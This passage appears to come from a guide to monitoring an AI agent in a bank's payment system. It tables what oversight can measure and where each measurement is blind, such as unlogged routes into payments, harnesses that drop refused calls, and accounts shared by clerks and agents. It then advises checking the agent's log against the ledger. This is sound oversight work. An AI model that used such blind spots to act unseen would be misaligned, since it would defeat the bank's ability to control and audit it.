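| Blocked and executed actions | Yes, if every action passes through a gateway | Other routes into the payment system |
| Attempted actions | Only with the provider's copy or a log outside the harness | Harnesses that drop refused calls |
| Settled state | Yes | Supplier files that keep no history of changes |
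| Record coverage | Yes, for payments and account changes | Clerks and agents that share an account |
| Quality of approvals | Yes, with planted errors | Staff who know that a test is under way |
| Triggers for a new test | Yes, for the bank's own changes | New kinds of fraud, and changes at a vendor |
| Failure rates near 1 in 10,000 | Only for common, routine payments | Too few cases of the unusual ones |

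Comparing the agent's log with the ledger is a sensible place to start, because the bank owns both and doesn't need a language model to judge them. If they disagree, the bank should find out why before using the log for any other measurement.
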